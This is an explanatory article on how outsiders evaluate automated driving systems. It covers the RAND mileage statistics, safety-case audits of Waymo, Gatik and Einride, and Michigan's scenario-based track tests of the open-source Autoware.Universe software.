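# Independent evaluation and red teaming of automated driving systems

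## What is an automated driving system, and what makes a test of one independent?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a vehicle, within set conditions and without human supervision. The most familiar examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs them in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta and other American cities, and the Chinese company Baidu runs its own in Wuhan. Developers test these systems heavily, and outsiders such as auditors, universities, security researchers, insurers and government agencies test them too. The outsiders differ a good deal in what they can see and how free they are to report it, which affects how far readers can rely on their findings.

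### What happens on a robotaxi trip

As an automated car drives, its sensors build up a picture of the street. Developers have argued for years over whether cameras alone are enough, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues firmly for using several kinds of sensor. The usual additions are radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Cameras work poorly in glare and darkness, but lidar supplies its own light.

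Prediction software then estimates what everyone nearby will do over the next few seconds, for example that the cyclist ahead will probably swing left around a parked van, or that the pedestrian at the kerb may step off. Planning software picks a path and a speed that suit the likely movements and leave some room for unlikely ones. Control software turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

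A car can crash even when all of these parts work. If it brakes hard for a good reason, it may be hit from behind, and if it lingers in a truck's blind spot, the truck may cut in. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, call this side of the problem behavioral safety and argue that checking hardware and software component by component misses it.

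If a road crew has coned off the lane in a way the software cannot interpret, the vehicle can send a request to a human agent in an office, who supplies information about the scene. Waymo calls this remote assistance and maintains that the car is still driving itself. But for an evaluator, the system under test includes the agents, their training and the data link.

The developer also decides where and when the car may drive. Engineers call this set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the operational design domain (ODD). A system for Phoenix may never need to cope with snow, but it must detect when it has reached the limit of what it can handle, which is hard. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after one of them failed to stop for a flooded high-speed road. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, the cars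 might slow down for standing water on such roads and then keep going.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, and the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) gives examples of each. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 system handles steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both at once. Both levels count as driver assistance because the driver must keep watching the road. Level 3, which first reached buyers in 2021, drives by itself in particular places or traffic conditions, but a human must take over when the system reaches the limits of those conditions. Level 4 needs no human inside its operational design domain (ODD), and robotaxis are in this category. Level 5, which nobody sells, would drive anywhere a person could.

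An automated driving system (ADS) is any system at Level 3 or above. The levels indicate who does the driving, not how safe the system is. A bad Level 4 system could easily be more dangerous than a Level 2 car with an attentive driver.

### Who runs the test, and on whose terms

First-party evaluation is a developer's testing of its own system, and outsiders see only some of it. Since 2017 developers have been able to send a voluntary safety self-assessment to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. The Congressional Research Service counted 33 companies that had done so by March 2026, and the public could read 24 of the documents. Liu and colleagues complain that such disclosures are thin and that developers keep most details of their test protocols private.

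A developer can also hire an outside firm to evaluate its system. This is second-party or contracted evaluation, and it brings in expertise from a firm with a reputation to protect. But the developer chooses the firm, agrees the scope and decides whether to hire it again. Waymo reports that its remote assistance programme has had an independent third-party audit. On the strict usage, any audit that a developer commissions is contracted, even if it is called third-party, though that alone is no reason to think its finding wrong.

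A third-party evaluator, in the strict sense, is a body that neither built the system nor answers to the developer for the result. Even such a body can be independent in some respects but not in others.

People who ask whether a test is independent usually ask who paid for it. The Congressional Research Service notes that universities and research institutes have often evaluated automated driving systems in partnership with the companies that make them, and a laboratory that hopes for another grant has a reason to soften its criticism. The choice of tests matters at least as much, and an evaluator with its own budget gains little independence if the developer makes that choice. A developer that knows the scenarios in advance can tune its software to them, and one that picks the scenarios can leave out those its system handles badly.

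A test's independence also depends on who controls the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, describes the problem in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not how many miles they drove or whether a human was at the wheel for those miles. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a crash rate, which is crashes divided by miles, from the required reports alone. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, along with files that let anyone redo its calculations. So although IIHS can choose its own methods and fund its own work, it still depends on a number that the company chose to release. It could not do the same study of a developer that keeps its mileage private.

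Finally, an independent tester needs permission to publish. A tester under a confidentiality agreement may find a fault and get it fixed without the public ever learning that the test took place. Good figures for vehicles are scarce, but in *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 channels for reporting flaws in AI systems in general and found that 9 allow public disclosure and only 3 let the reporter stay anonymous.

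Independent testing also depends on access to the system. Liu and colleagues propose a black-box test, in which the tester observes what the system does without seeing its internal workings. The tester doesn't need the developer's source code but still needs a car. An institute can buy a vehicle with driver assistance from a dealer, but robotaxi operators generally don't make their fleets available to outside testers. The Michigan-led group demonstrated its method on an open-source Level 4 system.

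### Four different questions

Suppose four teams of outsiders take an interest in that flooded road.

An auditor starts from the developer's documents, above all the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The auditor checks whether that argument is sound, asking, for example, whether the hazard analysis included standing water and what evidence supports the claim that the car will stop.

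A performance tester measures how well the car does, for example by flooding a stretch of test track, sending the car towards it fifty times and counting how often it stops. Liu and colleagues divide performance testing into two parts. One checks how the system handles known situations, much like a driving licence exam. The other estimates how often the system would crash across its whole ODD. It uses simulated traffic and importance sampling, a statistical technique that makes dangerous moments more frequent in the simulation and then corrects the estimated crash rate to account for this.

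A red team tries to make the driving system fail. It varies the depth of the water on the road, the light and the angle of approach, perhaps adds a car ahead that drives straight through, and keeps going until the system fails. One failure is enough to show that the system can fail, but not how often it would. Finding no failures is harder to interpret, because the team may have run out of time or ideas.

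The fourth team, which is preparing a threat assessment, would probably leave the flood out, because its job is to rank possible attacks and misuse by likelihood and harm. It might compare someone jamming the sensors with someone stealing a remote-assistance password, and decide which the testers should examine first.

Which of these an outsider can attempt depends partly on how far along the system is.

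| Stage | What there is to examine | Outside checks possible |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Hazard analysis, ODD, draft safety case | Audit of the argument; threat assessment |
| Simulation | Driving software in virtual traffic | Scenarios of the evaluator's choosing; crash-rate estimate; comparison of the simulator with real traffic |
| Track | A complete vehicle on a closed course | Tests of known situations; attacks on sensors and networks |
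| Supervised road driving | The vehicle in traffic, with a trained driver ready to take over | Ride-along observation; review of crash and takeover records |
| Driverless service | The fleet, its remote staff and its crash record | Studies of crashes and insurance claims; government investigations and recalls |
| Software update | The changed version | Repeat of earlier tests; audit of the case for the change; check that a recall repair works |

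Practice is much patchier than the right-hand column implies. Liu and colleagues write that there is still no systematic third-party testing programme, and the Congressional Research Service finds no standard way to evaluate systems from Level 2 to Level 4. Countries with type approval, where a government must approve a design before sale or use, have official checks in the earlier rows. In the United States, the compulsory federal checks are mostly near the bottom of the table, after the cars are on the road.

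### Why driving many miles is a weak test before launch

Another way to test a system is to let it drive a very long way with a trained driver behind the wheel, count what goes wrong and compare the result with human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the case against relying on this method by calculating how many miles would be enough. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

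The calculation begins with the most favorable case, in which the test cars never kill anyone. If *p* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of covering *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%, because any higher rate would make a run without deaths even less likely. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is about 3/*n* when *p* is small. This result is called the "rule of three."

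In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives an *n* of about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

This test is hard to pass, even for a system much safer than human drivers. A system with the same death rate as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a fifth of that rate would have only a 55% chance. A single death would not rule out meeting the same bound, but it would raise the distance needed to roughly 435 million miles.

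The easiest case is a fleet that drives without a failure. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate with some precision, and how far to show that the rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers.

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no events, a rate no worse than the human one (95% confidence) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
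| The system's rate to within 20%, if it is near the human one (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 80% power in the last row means that if a system really is 20% better, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. The hundred-car fleet would need to drive for about 500 years to reach that power for deaths. Injuries and crashes are more common, so they would take less time, but a developer would still need years of driving to demonstrate a modest improvement.

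The human benchmark also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates 1.10 for 2025, close to the 2013 rate, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. If that lower rate held for a full year, the distance an automated system would have to drive without a death would rise to about 303 million miles.

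All these calculations assume that the system doesn't change and that it drives on roads comparable to those behind the benchmark. Neither assumption holds very well. The Congressional Research Service points out that an updated system may perform differently from the version that drove the miles, and that robotaxis operate in small areas, so general driving statistics are a poor comparison.

Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, just short of the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but the company is not about to pass the RAND test. The total pools miles from many software releases, and Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, also lists a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, in which a car at about 95 miles per hour hit a line of stopped vehicles, including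 an empty Waymo, and one person died. Nobody would blame the robotaxi for that, but Waymo's published comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, as they must if the human figures do too, so the zero-event formula no longer applies. Almost by definition, these miles also came after launch, so they were never available to anyone deciding whether driverless service should begin.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers and third-party testers would need other methods alongside road driving, such as simulation, scenario tests and pilot programmes, as well as regulations that could change as evidence came in. They warned that even with every method in use, it might not be possible to establish that a system is safe before the public starts riding in it.

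## How do outside auditors examine a safety case?

A developer can't drive enough miles before launch to show that its system is safe, so it has to make a written argument from other evidence, called a safety case. Several industries used safety cases before car companies did. They often adopted them after disasters such as the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

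An auditor's job is to look for flaws in the safety case's argument. The best-known audits of driverless cars and trucks have focused more on how companies write and maintain their safety cases than on whether the conclusions are right. Most of these audits have been contracted evaluations, in which the developer hires the auditor.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim in a safety case is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car detects oncoming vehicles in time to turn safely." Evidence is whatever the developer offers to support the claim, such as test results or training records. The argument explains why the evidence, given certain assumptions, is enough to support the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so a full case has many layers.

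Waymo (2025) sets the absence of unreasonable risk as its top-level goal and uses twelve readiness criteria to judge whether a launch can go ahead. Those criteria feed into a wider safety case that also contains evidence about the company's processes. *Independently assessing the Safety Case for our Autonomous Trucks* describes an eight-part case from Einride, a Swedish company that builds electric trucks without a cab. The case covers topics ranging from the driving software to vehicle assembly and the right of staff to speak up about safety, so auditing all of it requires more than knowledge of software.

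### A left turn, taken apart

Suppose a developer claims that its cars make unprotected left turns safely within their operational design domain (ODD). These turns cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold it back. "Safely" is too vague to test, so the developer breaks the claim into smaller ones.

| Supporting claim | Evidence offered | Where an auditor would push |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects oncoming vehicles in time | Track tests with detection at 400 feet | Rain, glare, a bus blocking the view; how fast oncoming drivers really go |
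| It turns only into gaps that are long enough | Logs of 50,000 turns with a trained driver on board | Whether the driver took over before the bad turns could count |
| It handles surprises as well as an attentive human | 2,000 simulated conflicts without a collision | How engineers chose the conflicts; whether the simulator matches the road |
| It avoids junctions outside its ODD | Map rules that forbid certain turns | Who changes the map when road works begin |
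| Staff learn of problems after launch | Automatic alerts for hard braking | Whether anyone reads the alerts, and what they do next |

The detection claim depends on how much other drivers speed. The robotaxi detects oncoming cars at 400 feet and takes five seconds to turn. At the speed limit of 45 miles per hour, or 66 feet per second, an oncoming car covers 330 feet in that time, which leaves 70 feet to spare. A car going faster than 80 feet per second, or about 55 miles per hour, could be out of detection range when the turn begins and still arrive before it ends. An auditor would expect the safety case to state its assumption about speeding and back it with measurements from the roads in question.

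The simulated conflicts need similar treatment. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe Waymo's version of this test, in which another road user creates an emergency and the car has to brake or swerve. They compare the car with a model fitted to data on human driving. The model represents an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger.

If the imaginary developer runs 2,000 conflicts without a collision, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 collisions per thousand conflicts. Suppose the fleet makes 10,000 of these turns a day. If every turn involved a conflict, that bound would allow 15 collisions a day. If only one turn in a thousand does, as the developer claims, the bound falls to one collision in about 67 days. The whole improvement comes from the one-in-a-thousand figure, so the auditor will want to know who measured it and where. The rule of three also assumes that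 the 2,000 conflicts are a random sample of the ones the fleet will meet, which they are not if engineers wrote the scenarios at their desks.

A bigger problem with this case is that none of the five claims mentions pedestrians. A car can pick a safe gap in traffic and then turn into a crosswalk while someone is crossing. An auditor who only checks each claim against its evidence could approve all five without noticing the omission.

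### What the standards require of an assessor

The best-known standard for this work is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. UL Standards & Engagement credits Philip Koopman, a safety engineer then at the consultancy Edge Case Research, with driving its development. A developer that follows UL 4600 must write a safety case built from claims and work through long lists of prompts, which are hazards and complications that engineers might otherwise forget. The lists are meant to prevent omissions like the pedestrian in the crosswalk. Under the scope text that GlobalSpec reproduces, the developer must consider each prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable, even if the car doesn't handle everything on the lists perfectly.

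According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the developer needs an independent assessor, who can be one of its own employees. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence. Experts inside the development team do the substantive technical assessment. The assessor's report states how far the developer conforms to the standard and need not reveal what is in the case.

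UL 4600 sets no performance criteria and no acceptable level of risk, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the truck developer Kodiak put its safety case for driverless long-haul work at 93% complete. That figure presumably measures how much of the case the company has finished rather than how safe its trucks are, and the remaining 7% could easily include the hardest claims.

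The international standard ISO 15026-2 applies to assurance cases, including safety cases, for any kind of system. It requires a case to contain a top-level claim, an argument for that claim, and the supporting evidence and explicit assumptions. An assessor can use the standard to confirm that these parts are present and connected, but the 2011 edition expressly placed no requirements on the quality of their contents.

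SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Assessment of Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2025) is a 21-page guide to reviewing whether a safety case's arguments are credible and well supported. It comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group under SAE International. Reviewers who use it look for gaps, evaluate uncertainties, and consider whether the arguments are consistent with industry expectations. Checking against those expectations gives the industry some say in what counts as good enough.

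Waymo researchers Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues present their own scoring method in *Assessing a Safety Case*. They give each claim one score for whether the company has specified a process and another for whether it can demonstrate that staff apply it. They rate the evidence separately.

The same distinction helps in reading any audit announcement. Suppose the developer of the left-turning car has a rule that engineers must repeat the detection tests in heavy rain before each release. An auditor can confirm that the rule exists by reading it. To find out whether engineers follow it, the auditor might pull the records for ten past releases and interview the people who ran the tests. Even if both checks go well, the car could still fail to see oncoming traffic in heavy rain, because the tests were badly designed or someone misread the results. To check the conclusion itself, the auditor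 has to reanalyse the data or, better, test the car in heavy rain.

### What TÜV SÜD checked at Waymo

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, spent several months auditing two Waymo programmes, and Waymo announced the results in November 2025. One audit covered how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case. By Waymo's account, the auditors reviewed its policies for the whole process, including writing claims and identifying evidence. They also interviewed employees to check that people applied the policies consistently. They concluded that the programme followed all of the AVSC guidance and satisfied ISO 15026-2.

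So TÜV SÜD checked that the procedures existed and that staff followed them. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the auditors re-examined the evidence for particular claims or tested a car. The timing is also a little odd, because SAE International published the AVSC guidance on October 14, 2025, only weeks before Waymo's announcement. Much of the audit probably took place before the final text was out. The auditors may have worked from a draft, which would be reasonable, but Waymo doesn't explain.

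In the other audit, TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's remote assistance programme. It reviewed the agents' training and how the programme works in practice, and spent several days on site watching the operation. It found that Waymo's policies and practices matched a separate AVSC best practice on the subject. The site visit strengthens the audit because auditors who watch agents at work can notice a skipped step that no document would record.

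Waymo's public account of the audit was a blog post that quoted Bijoy Bhaskaran, TÜV SÜD's director of mobility. The post did not include the audit report, the number of claims or interviews in the sample, or any weaknesses that the auditors found. It also gave no response times or error rates for the remote agents. It said the audit verifies "over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence," which an audit of two management programmes can't do.

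The safety case also remains private. A few weeks before Waymo's announcement, a member of a mailing list on system safety asked whether the company had a public safety case that outsiders had verified. Ladkin (2025), in *Waymo cars coming to London*, replied that he didn't know, and that he would expect separate cases for California, Arizona and London. A reader could not answer the question from Waymo's announcement either.

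An audit can go deeper than this. Torc, which develops driverless trucks, hires a third party to assess whether its arguments are sufficient and how good the evidence is for each claim. In the left-turn example, that reviewer would ask where the one-in-a-thousand figure came from.

### Gatik's review and its corrected press release

Gatik runs driverless trucks between the warehouses and shops of large retailers. It started its first driverless service in 2021, with Walmart. In October 2024, it promised to keep its planned large-scale driverless operation off public roads until its safety case was "fully satisfied and closed," according to Transport Topics' *Gatik AI Partners With Experts for Autonomous Safety Audit*. Outside auditors would examine the whole operation, including testing and staff training.

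Gatik hired two firms for different jobs, though early coverage tended to describe both as outside examiners. According to Gatik's *Moving at the Speed of Safety* (2025), Edge Case Research supplied people and methods to support development, testing and safety engineering, while TÜV SÜD assessed the result. Its assessment was to cover six areas, including cybersecurity, organisational culture and compliance with UL 4600.

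The first results came in April 2025. In the original release, Gatik (2025) reported that TÜV SÜD had validated two phases of the work, on the safety case and on functional safety (protection against faults in the electronics and software). According to Gatik, TÜV SÜD had found "substantial rigor and compliance" with its own framework for autonomous vehicles. Gatik then withdrew the release, citing only "multiple revisions." In the replacement, Gatik (2025) called the review "a preliminary assessment" of its approach and a "progress checkpoint." It also changed the headline to describe an assessment instead of a validation, and presented compliance with relevant standards as still to come.

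The claim in the second version is much narrower than in the first, which reads as though an outside body had checked and approved Gatik's safety case. According to the second version, TÜV SÜD had looked at the company's method for developing a safety case and found it in line with TÜV SÜD's requirements at that stage. Articles based on the first version are still in circulation, such as Automated Warehouse's *Gatik autonomous trucks get safety validation from TUV SUD*.

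Gatik began driverless deliveries at scale in mid-2025, a few months after the checkpoint. In its launch statement, the company reported a successful independent review of "critical components" of its safety framework. That is a weaker claim than a safety case "fully satisfied and closed," and it leaves unclear whether TÜV SÜD ever finished the other areas. Gatik may well have closed its case internally before the launch, but it has not shown the public that an outsider agreed.

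The trucks seem to have done well since. Transportation Today's *Gatik becomes first U.S. company to use fully driverless trucks* reports the company's count of 60,000 driverless orders without incident, and Wasson (2026), in *Gatik raises $200M to scale driverless freight to thousands*, puts the total at 85,000 orders by August 2026. By the rule of three, 60,000 orders without incident are compatible with an incident rate of up to one in 20,000. This is useful evidence about minor incidents but weak evidence about deaths, and it depends on what Gatik counts as an incident.

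### When an update overtakes the audit

An audit describes a system as it was on a certain date. Suppose the developer of the left-turning car releases new software that is better at recognising cyclists but takes an extra half-second to confirm that an oncoming vehicle is there. The code for left turns is unchanged, but the car now needs 5.5 seconds of warning instead of five. A vehicle covers 400 feet in 5.5 seconds at just under 50 miles per hour, so the margin now covers oncoming vehicles only up to that speed, rather than up to about 55. The track results in the safety case are still accurate, but the claim they supported is now false for oncoming vehicles travelling between those two speeds.

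Auditing every release would be slow and expensive for software that changes often, so an auditor can instead examine how the company handles changes. For each update, engineers should identify which claims depend on the altered part, withdraw the evidence that no longer applies, repeat the tests behind it and get approval before the software reaches the fleet. The auditor can pick a few past updates and check whether the engineers took these steps. This works best when a change has traceable effects. A retrained neural network may behave differently in situations that nobody connected with the change, so the engineers' list of affected claims can be wrong even if they followed the procedure exactly.

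In May 2026 Einride hired TÜV SÜD for a review of this kind. Einride (2026) announced that the auditors would assess how it evaluates changes to its technology and operations, how it keeps its "living safety case" up to date, and who in the company is accountable for safety. The review was just starting, and the announcement contains no findings.

Einride and its auditor, TÜV SÜD, described the work differently, and the auditor's description is more reliable. Einride expected to be able to show regulators that "every part of its methodology" for making changes safely had been independently verified. Benjamin Koller of TÜV SÜD promised to assess how robust and mature the defined processes were, based on documented evidence.

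In spring 2025 the research institute RISE audited Einride's then-latest generation of vehicle and software and found its safety satisfactory for the intended design and ODD. An Einride executive, Nourie Boraie, later told RISE that the company had based four national licensing processes on that review. In September 2026 Einride announced a driverless truck in daily service on a public road in Germany, under a permit from the federal motor authority. As Einride moves into new countries and changes its software, the 2025 findings will apply less directly, and regulators will have to rely more on how well the company manages those changes.

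### The developer pays and keeps the report

In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman imagines an assessor who works for the head of engineering. The boss gets a huge bonus if the launch is on time, and has made it clear that an assessor who refuses to sign will lose the job to someone who will. Koopman argues that good intentions are a poor defence against incentives like these. His definition of an independent review requires technically competent reviewers who have no substantive incentive to reach one answer over another.

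An outside firm is better placed than that employee, but it presumably wants another contract. The usual reply is that a certifier depends on its reputation. Gatik credits TÜV SÜD with more than 670,000 certifications across many industries, so no single truck company's fee can matter much to it, and a scandal would cost far more. This argument is reasonable for the firm as a whole but less convincing for a local team whose workload depends on a few developers. It also assumes that outsiders would find out about a bad audit, which is hard when the report is private.

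Koopman also says that a consultant who helps a company prepare for an assessment cannot then carry it out independently. Gatik's arrangement meets this standard, since Edge Case Research helped with the engineering and TÜV SÜD did the assessment. Einride's relationship with RISE is less clear-cut. RISE reviewed the company's early design in 2019, evaluated its software against likely future rules, ran joint research projects with it, and later audited its trucks. RISE says it can point out which requirements apply but cannot tell a company how to solve a problem. Boraie says that Einride doesn't "write our own verdict" and that the RISE team has not been afraid to question the company. Both replies are plausible, though an auditor with no earlier ties to Einride would have been more independent and might have known much less about driverless trucks.

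Auditors also need the expertise to judge a safety case. Koopman warns that experts can easily tell a persuasive story to a reviewer who lacks their specialist knowledge, and that a review board may be strong on operations but weak on machine learning. For life-critical systems, UL 4600 requires an outside body to accredit the assessor's independence, and assessors must disclose the basis for their claim to competence. None of the announcements by Waymo, Gatik and Einride lists the auditors' machine learning qualifications.

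All the completed reviews described here ended well. Only careful companies may volunteer for an audit, but a company that failed one would also have little reason to announce it. Without knowing how many audits went badly, readers can't tell how hard they are to pass.

Companies have fair reasons to keep some of this material private, since a full safety case contains trade secrets and could help an attacker. But a short summary could give the software version, the number of claims the auditors sampled and any findings still open, while revealing few trade secrets and little that would help an attacker. A regulator can also read material that is withheld from the public. Sweden's transport agency required an independent review before it would approve Einride's trials. RISE's audit followed the agency's requirements, and the results went to the agency. Einride still chose the auditor, but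 it could not freely set the scope or suppress the results. The same limits applied to TÜV SÜD's audit of the driving-technology company Mobileye, which S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* (2026) reports was carried out against a European Union regulation.

The Swedish arrangement also settles what happens if an independent reviewer's assessment is negative, which Koopman recommends asking any company that has such a reviewer. In some companies a negative assessment blocks the release, and in others senior managers can overrule it. Koopman argues that requiring a positive assessment before launch turns the pressure to meet the deadline into a healthier pressure to pass. American developers face no such federal requirement, though a proposed programme called AV STEP would include independent assessment.

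Even a well-paid, fully independent auditor with a veto could spend months on a company's processes and learn little about how often its cars crash. Waymo's flooded-road recall came six months after the company announced its successful audits. The recall doesn't mean that TÜV SÜD got anything wrong, because it was auditing how Waymo manages its claims and may never have looked at one about standing water. Waymo could also fairly say that a good safety programme includes finding and repairing faults after launch.

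Bhaskaran defends the Waymo audit on the grounds that it covered evidence of implementation as well as alignment with standards. This is true, and such an audit is valuable before launch, when the cars have driven too few miles for a crash rate to mean much. If a company can't say which tests support which claims, or what an update has changed, it probably doesn't know how safe its cars are. Being able to explain these things makes the company more likely to be right about safety, but it doesn't remove the need to test the car.

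## How do track tests check known driving situations?

In a track test, testers put a car into a situation that engineers already know to be dangerous, such as another car cutting in, and record how the car responds. They can repeat the same situation many times, which is almost impossible on a public road. The hard part is choosing what to test, because a cut-in can happen at countless combinations of speed and distance, and testers only have time for a few dozen.

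Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan has developed the Behavioral Competency Test, a method for making that choice. A behavioral competency is the ability to handle one kind of situation the car will meet regularly, such as following another vehicle or turning right. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published results for 14 competencies. They did most of the work in simulation and a small part at Mcity, the university's test track.

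### Turning a cut-in into 36 test cases

The group first chooses competencies that suit the operational design domain (ODD), here daytime city driving in dry weather with a 30 mph speed limit. It chose 14 competencies, based on crash types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. The test therefore leaves out the types that made up more than a third of reported crashes.

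Next, the group describes each competency with a few variables. In the cut-in, the car under test drives straight ahead and another car moves into its lane. Cases differ only in the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move across. The other car then holds its speed and follows a fixed curve, whatever the car under test does. This makes the case easy to repeat, though a human driver who saw the danger might speed up or swerve back.

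To match the test's gaps and speeds to human driving, the group then mapped how often each combination occurred in 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic. This keeps the test close to what the car will meet on real roads.

The fourth step is to grade every combination by how hard the car must brake to avoid a crash. If the car reacts at once and is closing on the other car at *v* metres per second across a gap of *d* metres, it must decelerate by at least *v*²/(2*d*) metres per second every second. The last column of the table applies this simplified formula to a closing speed of 4 metres per second, or about 9 mph.

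| Risk level | Braking needed (m/s²) | Compared with human drivers in cut-ins | Gap when closing at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 0.27 | The gentlest fifth of braking | Over 30 m |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 | The next 70% | 4.1 to 30 m |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 | The hardest 10%, apart from the top 1% | 1.8 to 4.1 m |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 | The hardest 1% | 1.1 to 1.8 m |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 | More than tyres can manage on a dry road | Under 1.1 m |

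Finally, the group discards the trivial and infeasible cases and draws test cases from the other three levels, sampling more densely where the risk is high. This gives 36 cases for the cut-in and 783 for all 14 competencies. The group runs each case three times because driving software can behave differently each time. A collision in any run fails the case, and any failed case fails the competency.

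### What the 95% confidence rests on

Liu and colleagues aim to certify each competency with 95% confidence. Since nobody can test every combination of gap and speed, they assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Each pass therefore covers a neighbourhood on the map. Its radius is one divided by the risk of the case, so passes in riskier cases cover less of the map.

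The 95% confidence in the rule of three comes from random sampling and needs no assumption about similar cases. The group's confidence figure depends on the chance that the car would fail in a case close to one it passed, which the group set to zero without measuring it. Its formula then gives 100% confidence in the covered area after a single pass, so the group's 95% presumably describes how much of the map the cases cover. Coverage is worth knowing, but a reader could easily mistake the figure for a 95% chance that the car is competent.

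The group's own results include failures and passes at nearly the same time to contact. In one case, another vehicle turned right across the path of the car under test. When the run started 1.25 seconds from contact, the software never braked and the cars collided. In two repeats that started at 1.26 to 1.28 seconds, it braked and avoided the crash. Four cases with an oncoming car started between 2.18 and 2.28 seconds from contact. The car under test avoided a crash in all three runs of one case and crashed in every run of the other three. It failed both competencies overall, so the group did not wrongly certify it. Still, given results like these, zero is a poor estimate of the chance of a hidden failure.

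More worryingly, the same driving software did worse in two situations than it had in an earlier round. In May 2025, when the group still called this the Driver Licensing Test, Liu and colleagues reported that the software had passed all 53 cases of an unprotected left turn and all 40 cases of merging into a roundabout. In the 2026 round, it failed five of 91 left-turn cases and four of 40 merging cases. Two other verdicts changed from fail to pass, so the total stayed at six out of 14. The group doesn't explain the changes, which could come from newer software, a different simulator setup or a fresh draw of cases. If the fresh draw is responsible, the software passed 53 left-turn cases in a row in 2025 even though it would have failed others.

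### How Autoware.Universe did

The open-source system in both rounds was Autoware.Universe, which many researchers use. The group says the system may not match commercial ones such as Waymo's. Autoware's score is therefore very weak evidence of how the robotaxis now carrying passengers would perform.

The testers also bypassed the software's perception and gave it the true position of everything nearby. The fault in every simulated collision must therefore lie in predicting what others would do, planning a response or carrying it out.

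| Competency | Cases, 2026 | Runs with a collision, 2026 | Result, 2026 | Result, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Fail | Fail |
| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail | Fail |
| Another car turning left across the path | 99 | 55.6% | Fail | Fail |
| Another car merging into a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% | Fail | Fail |
| Making a right turn | 37 | 32.4% | Fail | Fail |
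| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | Fail | Pass |
| Another car turning right across the path | 72 | 2.8% | Fail | Fail |
| Making an unprotected left turn | 91 | 2.6% | Fail | Pass |
| Another car cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Car in the next lane drifting over | 36 | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Following another car | 40 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
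| Stopped car partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Traffic light turning yellow | 40 | 0% | Pass | Pass |

The pedestrian results are the most alarming. When a pedestrian stepped into the road away from a crosswalk, the car hit them in 78 of 99 runs, including 21 of the 27 runs that the group had graded as low risk. The car was traveling at only 11 mph. It typically began to brake one to three seconds after the pedestrian started to cross, and then braked too gently. In 15 of the 21 runs without a collision, the car passed before the pedestrian reached its path. The same software hit nobody in 150 runs at a marked crosswalk, apparently because it relies on the map to predict where people will cross.

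In 153 runs, an oncoming car drifted into the lane of the car under test, which needed to move aside. The car under test sometimes slowed down but never moved aside. It crashed in 109 runs, and in the rest it avoided a crash only because the oncoming car had not come far enough across.

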